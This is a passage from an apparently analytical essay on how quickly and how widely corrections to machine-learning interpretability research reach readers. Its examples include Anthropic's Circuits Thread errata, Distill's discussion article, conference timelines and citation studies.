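| Crosscoders: the three groups as an artifact | 25 October 2024 | 2025 | About half a year | Minder and colleagues |
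| Overlap between languages depends on text length | 27 March 2025 | 29 September 2025 | 186 | The team |
| Picture of features as evenly spaced directions | 14 September 2022 | 4 October 2023 | 385 | The team |
| Gaussian process tutorial: inconsistent terms | 2 April 2019 | 7 September 2021 | 889 | A reader |
| Gaussian process tutorial: variance in a diagram | 2 April 2019 | 2 February 2024 | 1,767 | A reader |
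| Composition diagram | 22 December 2021 | Undated | Over a year | Not stated |
| Starting values in the January 2025 recipe | 27 January 2025 | Undated | Unknown | Not stated |

Strictly defined, the disclosure lag is zero for two of these rows, because the team had disclosed the problem by the time it published the work. Bricken and colleagues wrote in the original paper that they couldn't explain the ultralow density cluster, and Templeton, Batson and Henighan explained it 142 days later. Five months before it published the circuit-tracing papers, the team warned that a transcoder's account could differ from what the model does.

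The 117-day figure for crosscoders, by contrast, understates the delay. The team's follow-up explained why exclusive features fired so often but did not correct the mistaken finding of three groups, which stood for about half a year.

The shortest lags for training advice also depended on the schedule of the Circuits Updates. The team reported the ghost grads bug and withdrew its advice on Beta1, each in the first update after the original recommendation. It could hardly have been quicker without publishing between updates. If problems turn up at random times and a team publishes every T days, the average delay before a finding is published is T/2 days. That is about 15 days on the monthly schedule of early 2024, and about 94 days in a gap like the 187 days between the November 2025 and June 2026 updates. The team can avoid this delay by posting a separate note or editing a page, as it did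 for the missing credit in 2025.

### Reasons to credit the formats

The best argument for the Circuits Updates is that they make it easy to decide to publish. In March 2024 Templeton, Conerly and colleagues withdrew their advice on ghost grads while they were still checking the changes that had replaced it. They explained those changes 36 days later. In a journal, the withdrawal and the explanation would probably have appeared together, and the correction would have taken 94 days instead of 58.

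Many small errors would go unreported if they couldn't be corrected in a quick note. *Position* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025), a paper on how machine learning conferences deal with errors, describes a researcher who found that a new training algorithm had been compared with a badly tuned rival. He said publicly that the field wouldn't value a paper about this, and he documented the finding only on Twitter. Conerly's bug was about as small, but he had a place to publish the correction.

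The formats also have no queue for corrections. Anthropic needed no outside approval for the February or March notices, and a Distill reader with a GitHub account could report an error at any time.

### Reasons to doubt them

A format that makes corrections easy to publish does the same for claims that need correcting. If Jermyn and Templeton had waited a month before recommending ghost grads, they would probably have known how little the technique helped larger models, and there would have been much less to correct.

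This can make an average lag misleading. Suppose a team makes ten errors. Its own continuing work would expose eight of them within 30 days and the other two after 400. If the team publishes at once, the average lag is

(8 × 30 + 2 × 400) / 10 = 104 days

If the team keeps working for 60 days before publishing, it catches the eight easy errors in private, and readers see only the two hard ones, each with a lag of 340 days. The slower team's average lag is more than three times as long, but its published errors stand uncorrected for 680 days in total, against 1,040 for the faster team. The faster team's readers get its correct results two months earlier, which may be worth a few mistakes for a training recipe.

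Researchers also correct work sooner when they are still using it. The team revised its advice on Beta1 after 27 days and its rejection of the tanh penalty after 126. Both had appeared on the same page on the same day, so the format can't explain the difference. The team trained SAEs constantly and would have noticed quickly if the Beta1 setting had stopped helping. It had put tanh aside, and reconsidered the rejection only when an experiment on other designs happened to be relevant. The composition diagram belonged to a finished paper, and its correction took over a year to appear on the page.

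The table can include only errors that have been disclosed, which favors recent papers most because people have had less time to find their errors. Anthropic's paper on the representations that Claude can report on came out on 6 July 2026, so any correction to it by 7 October would have had a lag of at most 93 days. If its first serious error takes two years to find, the table won't be able to include it until 2028.

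The formats probably shortened the time it took to decide on corrections and publish them, at least for small technical errors. There is much less reason to think they helped anyone find problems sooner. The discussion article is the most likely exception, because Distill asked people to examine the paper, though some of the commenters were already working on its results when Distill's editors approached them.

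### The conference timetable

Ilyas and colleagues also submitted their paper to NeurIPS, so Distill's 92 days can be compared with a conference review of the same work. The 2019 submission deadline was 23 May, and reviewers had from 18 June to 15 July. Authors could respond until 1 August and received decisions on 4 September, 104 days after the deadline. The conference opened on 8 December, 199 days after the deadline.

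Distill published its discussion 29 days before the NeurIPS decisions. The conference's reviewers had finished three weeks before the discussion appeared, but their reports were still confidential. The area chair, who oversees the reviewers, called the work "a very good paper" and urged Ilyas and colleagues to carry out the reviewers' suggestions. Peer review can also improve a paper, but the public couldn't follow this review as it happened.

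A critic who wanted to answer the paper at the same conference would have had 17 days after it appeared to submit a reply. Some of Distill's commenters spent weeks on their experiments, so they would probably have missed the deadline and gone to another conference or waited a year. The timetable has not shortened since. For 2026, NeurIPS's full-paper deadline was 6 May, and authors received reviews on 22 July. The main conference starts on 9 December, 217 days after the deadline.

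Those days should not all count as delay, because researchers in this field post preprints. Ilyas and colleagues made their paper public 17 days before the NeurIPS deadline, and a critic can do the same. Disclosure lag ends with the first public notice, so it should be measured to the preprint. Minder and colleagues' correction of the crosscoder result appeared as a preprint after about half a year and at a conference after more than 13 months. Measured to the preprint, the ordinary academic route was about as fast as the team's own note on language overlap, which took 186 days.

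Conferences handle corrections much worse once a paper is in the proceedings. According to Schaeffer and colleagues, the largest machine learning conferences generally have no editorial board that can remove a flawed paper and no way to attach an erratum. ICLR, another large conference, allows public comments, but they carry little weight. Otherwise, corrections depend on the authors.

Schaeffer and colleagues' examples give a rough idea of the delays. Critics contested two prize-winning papers, from 2022 and 2023, within the same year. A 2020 formula for how far a language model's output shifts when one generates several answers and keeps the best went uncorrected for about four years, until later papers showed that it gives only an upper limit. As far as Schaeffer and colleagues know, nobody has gone back to the studies that relied on it. A 2018 claim that networks trained to navigate develop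 brain-like representations also went uncorrected for four years. One co-author said publicly that his colleague's results for a 2014 method of representing documents as vectors were not reproducible, but the comments were scattered across the internet until two researchers pieced the story together in 2023.

Like the Thread's corrections, these cases are not a fair sample. Schaeffer and colleagues picked them to show that the field has a problem, and some of these researchers wrote critiques on the list, including the one about navigation. They acknowledge that each anecdote probably has another side. The fastest objections in their list were mostly preprints, blog posts and social media threads, which need no review either.

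### A track for refutations and critiques

Schaeffer and colleagues propose that NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR each open a "Refutations and Critiques" track. Researchers would submit criticism of published work, including their own, and the criticized authors would take part in the review. Reviewers would assess whether a critique is rigorous, constructive and important to the field.

The track would do little to shorten the time it takes to publish, because it would keep the conferences' existing timelines and review processes. Its main effect would be to give someone who finds a badly tuned comparison a reason to write it up, since a critique accepted at NeurIPS counts on a CV and a Twitter thread doesn't. It might also help people find errors. Schaeffer and colleagues argue that discovering and proving a deep flaw takes much longer than the few weeks reviewers get, and a critic could spend a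 year on one paper and submit to the next conference.

The proposed rules would exclude most of the small corrections in the table. Under them, reviewers should reject a submission that only disputes attribution or "nitpick[s] minor details". That rules out submissions about the missing credit that Sharkey pointed out, the missing square root in the SAE recipe, and probably the ghost grads bug. A critique track would suit something like Minder and colleagues' paper, but it would not replace a page of lab notes for small corrections.

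NeurIPS has taken up part of the idea. It published the proposal among its position papers in 2025 and included it in *Strengthening the AI Research Ecosystem*, a panel on the field's weaknesses. For 2026 it made an official track of the Machine Learning Reproducibility Challenge, which since 2018 has invited researchers to repeat published results. NeurIPS's *MLRC 2026* (2026) calls this the challenge's first dedicated home inside a major machine learning conference. According to NeurIPS's *Call for Reproducibility Papers*, the track is an experiment, and authors will present accepted papers only at the conference's Sydney site.

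Reproducibility is a narrower aim than critique, as Schaeffer and colleagues point out, because a result can be reproducible and still be misinterpreted. Kissane and colleagues' crosscoder study reproduced an artifact, yet it would have counted as a success in a track that rewarded only successful or failed replication.

Critics who submit to a journal with rolling review don't have to wait for a deadline. NeurIPS (2026) will give 88 journal papers a place at this year's conference, 64 of them from *Transactions on Machine Learning Research*, which accepts submissions all year and explicitly invites reproducibility studies. But critics still have to persuade reviewers who may not care about the paper being criticized. Schaeffer and colleagues mention a critic who submitted his study to that journal because of the invitation, and had to push back hard against the reviewers' indifference before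 the journal accepted it.

### What a proper test would need

The easiest improvement would be to date every notice, as the team did for Peigné's earlier work but not for the erratum in the January 2025 recipe. If each notice gave both the date someone found the error and the date the notice was posted, readers could see how long each step took. For old notices, archived copies of the page could narrow down the posting date.

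A test also has to start from errors found by someone other than the authors, instead of from corrections. *Machine learning research is not serious research* (Jessica, 2026) describes an independent analysis that found at least 53 papers accepted at NeurIPS 2025 with at least one hallucinated reference, meaning a citation to a work that doesn't exist. A researcher could follow all 53 and record how long each took to be corrected, or how long it has gone uncorrected, so that errors nobody fixes stay in the count. In late January 2026, the month after the conference, computer scientists were still debating whether such papers should be corrected or retracted.

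False references are unusually easy to find, however, and a paper's results can be correct even if one of its references is false. Checking a claim about a model's features means rerunning the experiment, which people outside Anthropic can't do on Claude.

The comparison papers should come from venues without editable pages or regular updates, and should match the Thread's papers in subject, age and readership. Readership matters because more readers might notice more mistakes. It matters at least as much whether a paper's code and models were released, given how much Distill's editors thought this had helped their commenters. The Thread has published only a few dozen papers and notes, so even a careful comparison would reveal only a large difference in how quickly papers were corrected.

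Comparing publications that share a flawed method would avoid some of these problems. The crosscoder penalty misled Anthropic's team and Kissane's in the same way, and presumably others who used it. A researcher could list every publication that relied on the standard penalty to call features exclusive, then record which ones received a notice and how long after the release of Minder and colleagues' paper. Everyone would have had the same error and the same chance to hear of it, so differences in the delay would depend more on where and how people published. This would measure only how long people took to decide on a correction and publish it, since somebody else had already found the error.

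Testing whether commissioned critics find more problems would require assigning them to papers at random. Schaeffer and colleagues suggest starting their track with a pilot. A conference could randomly choose half of its prize-winning papers, organise discussions like Distill's for them, and count the problems found in each half within a year. Distill needed two editors and six commenters for one paper, so a trial with ten discussions would take about twenty editors and sixty commenters.

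## Whether readers of the original see the correction

Even if a team corrects a claim within weeks, most people may still believe the old version, because the corrected page is only one place they might read about it. People also read PDF copies, papers that cite the work, course notes and blog posts, and some only run code that somebody else wrote from the published description.

Strictly speaking, reach counts only people who read the original. But an old claim misleads those who pick it up elsewhere just as easily, so it makes sense to count them too. If sₖ is the share of people who meet a claim by route k, and qₖ is the chance that someone on that route learns of the correction, then

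reach = Σ sₖ qₖ

Suppose half of a paper's readers use the web page, a fifth read a PDF copy and the rest rely on somebody's notes. If 80% of the web readers notice a correction on the page and nobody else hears of it, it reaches 40% of all readers. A notice that no web reader could miss would raise that to 50%. Adding the ordinary notice to the PDF, where 80% would also notice it, would raise it to 56%. These shares are invented, and Anthropic doesn't seem to have published the real ones for the Thread.

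### PDF copies and the company page

Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) argued in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* that induction heads may be the main mechanism by which a language model uses earlier text to predict later text. They published the paper on the Thread in March 2022 and added a PDF copy in September to arXiv, where most machine learning researchers post preprints. They recommend the web version in the PDF, but the PDF also includes the comments from outside researchers, followed by a change log.

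One of those comments qualifies the 2021 framework paper. Adam Scherlis of Redwood Research tested the simple account of induction heads on two-layer models that Redwood had studied. He replaced a head's attention scores with an idealised version and measured how much of the head's benefit survived:

share recovered = (L_removed − L_idealised) / (L_removed − L_original)

L is the model's prediction error with the head knocked out, replaced by the idealised head, or left as it is. An idealised previous-token head recovered 99%. An idealised induction head, which attended only to the first token and to any token that had directly followed an earlier copy of the current one, recovered about 65%. Letting it also match pairs of tokens added 10 points, leaving about a quarter unexplained.

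In his summary on the 2021 page, Olah gives no such figures and says only that other researchers had characterised induction heads more rigorously. A reader of the sequel's PDF therefore learns more about the limits of the original claim than a reader of the original.

The change log has one entry, dated 20 September 2022, 196 days after publication. It records a correction to the definition of an induction head. According to the entry, the definition had wrongly described the head as attending to "tokens that were preceded by the current token". The corrected definition has "were followed by" instead of "were preceded by".

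The correction seems to have introduced an error. If a letter begins "dear Mrs Okafor" and ends "dear Mrs", an induction head at the last "Mrs" should attend to "Okafor", because "Okafor" came after the earlier "Mrs". Under the new wording, it would attend to tokens followed by "Mrs", so it would attend to "dear" and predict it. The next sentence of the definition still describes the head as attending to the token that should come next, which is "Okafor". Tom Lieberum's comment in the same PDF restates the criterion correctly.

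Olsson and colleagues logged the old wording, the new wording and the date, so readers can work out what changed and when. A silent edit would have left readers with two contradictory sentences and no way to tell which was original.

The PDF also has a footnote in which the authors admit a mistake in one of their tests for induction heads. They forgot to put the usual start marker at the beginning of the sequence, so some heads scored lower than they should have. A mistake disclosed this way needs no later notice because the footnote is in every copy, but it is the 31st footnote of a long paper, so few people are likely to read it.

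The arXiv copy of *Toy Models of Superposition* dates from September 2022, about a week or two after the paper appeared on the Thread. Its list of open questions refers to Tom McGrath's comment on the smallest case, but the copy is too early to include Marius Hobbhahn's comment, written after January 2023, or any later changes to the web page.

More important is what the team later stopped believing. According to the PDF, in a suitable network without superposition "features would simply correspond to neurons", so researchers could list a model's features by going through its neurons. The authors proposed two ways to get there. One was to add a penalty on the neurons' activity,

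new loss = old loss + λ Σ |hᵢ|

where hᵢ is the activation of neuron *i*. They expected this to work but to hurt performance. The other was a mixture-of-experts model, which divides its neurons into blocks and runs only a few of them on each input. If idle neurons cost nothing, a model has less reason to use superposition.

In October 2023, Bricken and colleagues found that neurons can respond to unrelated things even without superposition, which removes the main reason to want models that lack it. The PDF still presents the strategy as open, and people who don't read the later paper won't learn otherwise.

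Anthropic's company page for the 2021 framework is the least worrying of these copies. It has no correction, but it makes no claims that need one. The page contains only the title, links to unrelated company news and a button that leads to the paper, which has the correction box.

### Explanations by other people

The framework paper is long and mathematical, so many newcomers first encounter it through a summary. Three explanations written between 2024 and 2026 needed the corrected diagram to different degrees, but none mentions it. These examples may not be representative of other explanations.

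In *Formulation*, their notes for a course on neural networks, Loftus, Ripa and Troitskii (2024) explain how attention heads move information and work through zero-layer and one-layer models. They stop before the two-layer model that the faulty diagram belongs to, so leaving out the correction does their students no harm.

One reader, in personal study notes from 2025 on the paper by Elhage and colleagues, describes the composition score as a "weird cosine similarity esque thing for matrices" and reports the finding as "only K composition really happens". This is half of the sentence that the bug affected. The other half says that only one first-layer head takes part. The corrected plot contradicts that half most clearly, and the reader doesn't repeat it.

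*[Review] A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (2026), a blog post from April of that year, is more careful. Its author writes that the two-layer model uses composition almost entirely to build induction heads. This is still roughly true after the correction, because the main addition in the new plot is a second source for two of those heads. But the post covers only the simplest mechanism, with a single previous-token head. It also describes the tests with random tokens and eigenvalues, which the bug did not affect.

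A reader of either blog would get a slightly simplified picture of a very small model. People who try to reproduce the diagram are the most likely to have trouble. If they compute the scores correctly, their plot won't match the published one, and those who have read only a summary may spend a day looking for a bug in their own code.

The correction box has no date, which makes these cases harder to judge. It was added in 2023 or later, so it was probably there when the writer of the 2025 notes read the page, but this can't be confirmed from the page itself. If it was there, he may have overlooked it or thought it too minor to mention.

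Both blog authors also repeat the account of one-layer models as collections of skip-trigrams, and neither mentions the objection that attention makes these rules compete. They couldn't have learned of the objection from the original page, which still has no note on it.

### Withdrawn advice in other people's code

In January 2024, Anthropic's team recommended an extra training loss called ghost grads, which it dropped in March. Other researchers added ghost grads to their code almost immediately after the recommendation, and some implemented them incorrectly. In the winter of 2023–24, a participant in a mentoring programme for AI safety researchers released *Open Source Sparse Autoencoders for all Residual Stream Layers of GPT2-Small*, and later added a notice that ghost grads hadn't worked as intended because the code computed exp(ReLU(p)) instead of exp(p).

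The difference looks small but has a large effect on training. Ghost grads relies on the exponential's slope to raise a dead feature's negative pre-activation p. The faulty code applied ReLU first, which turns every negative p into zero, so for a dead feature it always computed exp(0) = 1, whose slope with respect to p is zero. Training could change a dead feature's output direction but couldn't make the feature fire.

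The author judged the resulting SAEs "still quite good". Few features had died in the later layers, but the author attributed this to having given those SAEs fewer features. Anthropic's code had a different ghost grads bug that winter and also produced good SAEs. Because so many other settings affected the outcome, a good result was very weak evidence that the method was working.

*A note on ghost grads*, an undated tutorial, warns of another mistake, which its author had seen in at least two independent implementations. An SAE's reconstruction x̂ already includes a constant vector b, so the dead features should make up only what is left over:

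W f_dead ≈ x − x̂

Here W is the matrix of feature directions and f_dead is the list of the dead features' strengths. Some programmers added b on the left-hand side, as they would in an ordinary reconstruction. The dead features are then trained to fit x − x̂ − b instead of x − x̂. In one dimension, if the SAE's error is 0.5 and b is 2, the target becomes −1.5 instead of 0.5. The features are therefore trained mostly to cancel b, which the SAE needs.

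The tutorial doesn't mention that Anthropic withdrew the method. It is undated and may predate March 2024. It links to the January post, where Anthropic's banner now appears above the method, so readers who click the link will see a warning, but those who copy the formula straight from the tutorial won't.

Some researchers probably kept using ghost grads after hearing of the withdrawal, and they may have been right to. Anthropic withdrew the advice because the method no longer helped with its own improved recipe, not because it did harm. In the GPT-2 SAEs, a correct implementation left fewer dead features, and Google DeepMind's team got a rescaled version to match resampling. In June 2024, three months after the withdrawal, OpenAI's researchers published a related extra loss for dead features, and at least one open-source library set out to follow OpenAI's recipe. Someone still using ghost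 grads in 2025 may have missed the notice, or may have tested the method and liked the result, and their code would look the same in both cases.

Code can also alert people to a correction more effectively than a web page. SAELens is an open-source library for training SAEs, and its developers removed the ghost grads switch in version 6, according to documentation from Nous Research. A user who upgrades with old settings will presumably find out when they try to use the method, without reading anything from Anthropic. The developers removed several other old options at the same time, including some for starting values, so this looks more like a reorganisation than a judgement on ghost grads.

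The newer advice may have spread the same way. The example settings in *Training SAEs*, Decode Research's guide to the same library, increase the sparsity penalty gradually at the start of training, as Anthropic's team had recommended in the April 2024 recipe that replaced ghost grads. The guide's users get the current practice by default, whether or not they have heard of the old one.

The wrong starting values in the January 2025 recipe are much harder to trace. Nobody seems to have reported copying them. A range of 1/n in someone's code looks like an ordinary choice, and an SAE that trained a little badly because of it would not stand out. A researcher could search public code for the formula, but would then have to show that it came from the recipe.

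### Citations of a paper and its critics

"A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits" (2021) includes a suggested citation with the authors, title, website and year, and a BibTeX entry that adds the web address. Neither has a DOI or a version date, and neither shows that the paper was corrected. Readers who follow the web address reach the live page, where a box contains the correction. Readers who follow a reference to a PDF copy see the text as it was when the authors uploaded the file.

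Distill's discussion of the adversarial examples paper is easier to cite. It has its own entry in the ML Anthology, under Engstrom and colleagues, with a DOI. Its title also includes the full title of the disputed paper, so anyone who searches for the paper by name is likely to see the criticism in the same results, even if they have never heard of Distill. None of the Thread's later notes on its own papers has this advantage. Someone searching for *Circuit Tracing*, for example, is not especially likely to find *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*.

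Comparing citations of the paper with citations of its critics would show how often the two are cited together, but the ML Anthology entry has no citation count. The discussion has eight citable parts (the main article, six comments and the authors' replies). Some later authors will cite Nakkiran's comment alone and others the whole discussion, so a fair count has to combine citations of all eight parts without counting a citing paper twice. The result also depends on the date of the count, because both totals keep rising. Even then, some citations of the discussion might be meant to support the paper, since the commenters replicated its main experiment.

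### Evidence from other sciences

In 2011 Jeannette Banobi and two colleagues at the University of Washington studied citations of seven well-known fisheries papers that other scientists had rebutted. All seven had appeared in *Nature* or *Science*, according to The Scholarly Kitchen's *Is Something Fishy Going On?* (2011). According to F1000's *Rebut this–nobody will take any notice*, other papers had cited the seven originals 2,982 times and their 24 rebuttals 323 times, an average of about 426 citations per original and 13 per rebuttal. Per year, the originals received 17 times as many citations.

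The gap in citations overstates how many people missed the criticism. Scientists cite a famous paper for its data, its method or its topic, but have reason to cite a rebuttal only when they discuss the disputed point. The sample is also small, with seven papers from one field, and articles in *Nature* and *Science* attract far more citations than most.

The wording of later citations is better evidence of whether readers saw a correction. *Citation patterns following a strongly contradictory replication result* (Hardwicke, Szűcs and colleagues, 2021) followed four psychology findings that large multi-laboratory projects had failed to reproduce. The replications contradicted and outweighed the earlier evidence. Most articles that went on citing the original studies didn't cite the replication. Among those that cited the replication and still cited the original favourably, about half explicitly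 defended the original, and the rest gave no reason for setting the contradiction aside.

*Nonreplicable publications are cited more than replicable ones* (Serra-Garcia and Gneezy, 2021) covered a wider range of papers, from leading psychology and economics journals and from general science journals. Papers that failed to replicate were cited more than those that replicated, and the difference didn't change after the failures became public. Only 12% of the later citations of a failed finding acknowledged the failure.

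People who cite a paper in print are specialists with good reason to check the literature, yet only 12% of their citations mentioned the problem. Some of the others must have known about it and left it out, so 12% is a rough figure that understates how many had heard. Ordinary readers probably hear of a problem less often than specialists do.

Two other studies disagree about whether citations fall at all. *The Effect of Replications on Citation Patterns* looked at 95 replications from a single large psychology project and found little evidence that researchers adjusted their citations in response. *Failing to replicate predicts citation declines in psychology* (2023) estimated that citations to 228 papers that had failed to replicate fell by an average of 14% over 14 years.

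In the larger study, the fall in citations grew over time. This may explain much of the disagreement, since a study that follows papers for only a few years would measure the fall when it was smallest. The 95 replications also came from one project, and a researcher who knew its overall result might never have learned how a particular paper had fared. The larger study is the best reason to think that science does correct its citations, though slowly and modestly.

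These studies may not apply well to Distill or the Thread. A failed replication casts doubt on the whole finding, whereas most of the Thread's corrections concern a diagram, a setting or one pattern among several. The critics in psychology usually published separate articles and couldn't add a note to the original, so the figures mostly describe cases where the original didn't link to the correction. Anthropic can add such links on its own pages, but it can't update downloaded PDFs or other people's blog posts.

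### Ways to reach more readers

The simplest improvement is a dated banner that contains the correction itself. With "Our views on ghost grads have changed", readers have to click to learn how, whereas "Since March 2024 we have seen no meaningful improvement from ghost grads" gives them the correction on the page and lets anyone who has written a tutorial see whether it is out of date. Banners can be placed beside each affected sentence as well as at the top of the section. They don't reach people who read the page before the banner was added and never return.

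To correct a PDF copy, authors have to issue a new file. On arXiv, they can upload a revised version, and the site keeps the earlier ones with their dates. Ilyas and colleagues uploaded a revision six days after Distill published its discussion. For a paper like *Toy Models of Superposition*, a new version could add the later comments and a sentence about the abandoned strategy. People who had already saved the paper would still have the old version, and a citation that gives only the year doesn't show which version the citing author read.

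Update metadata could help readers who have saved a copy of a paper. When a journal publishes a correction, it can register that the notice's DOI updates the article's DOI. Reference managers, the programs in which researchers store their papers, can then check that register and flag affected papers in a user's library. This is the only remedy here that can reach someone who read a paper years ago and isn't looking for news about it.

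Registering a correction also requires the most work from the publisher. Distill's articles have DOIs, but its practice was to change the page under the same DOI, which leaves nothing to register, and the journal now has no active editors to file notices. The framework paper's recommended citation has no DOI. Anthropic could get DOIs by depositing its papers with an archive that issues one for each version, and then register any correction. That seems worth doing for a wrong result in a widely cited paper, but not for a tip about one training setting.

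The librarian Norman (2011), discussing the fisheries study in *Citing wrong 'uns*, wrote that the only way to find retractions was to look for them or ask someone else, such as a librarian, to do so. A reader of the Thread who wants to know whether a paper is still valid is in much the same position. Nobody but the authors has a list, and Olah had only mentioned in a forum that he planned to make one.

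Feeds and comment digests, such as the one in the January 2024 update, can reach people who read a paper before its correction banner went up. A feed entry titled "Correction to the composition diagram" would take a minute to write. But subscribers to a research group's feed are the readers most likely to hear about a correction anyway. If a tenth of a paper's readers subscribe and half of those would have heard from a colleague, the feed brings the correction to only another 5% of readers.

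When a correction concerns a method, the most effective step may be to tell the people who maintain the software. A few developers maintain the libraries that many SAE researchers use, and they can add a warning that appears when someone turns on an outdated option. Anthropic's team could have sent those developers a short message in March 2024. The developers would still have had to decide whether the withdrawal applied to their users, many of whom were training SAEs on much smaller models, and some users would have missed the warning because they stayed on an old version of the library.

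People who cite a paper can also help readers see corrections. *Toy Models of Superposition* links to both a paper by Gabriel Goh and an archived backup of it, so a reader can compare the current page with the saved one. If a course instructor gives both links, students get the latest version and can see what has changed since the instructor wrote the notes. But the instructor has to know that the page might change, and students have to care enough to open both links.
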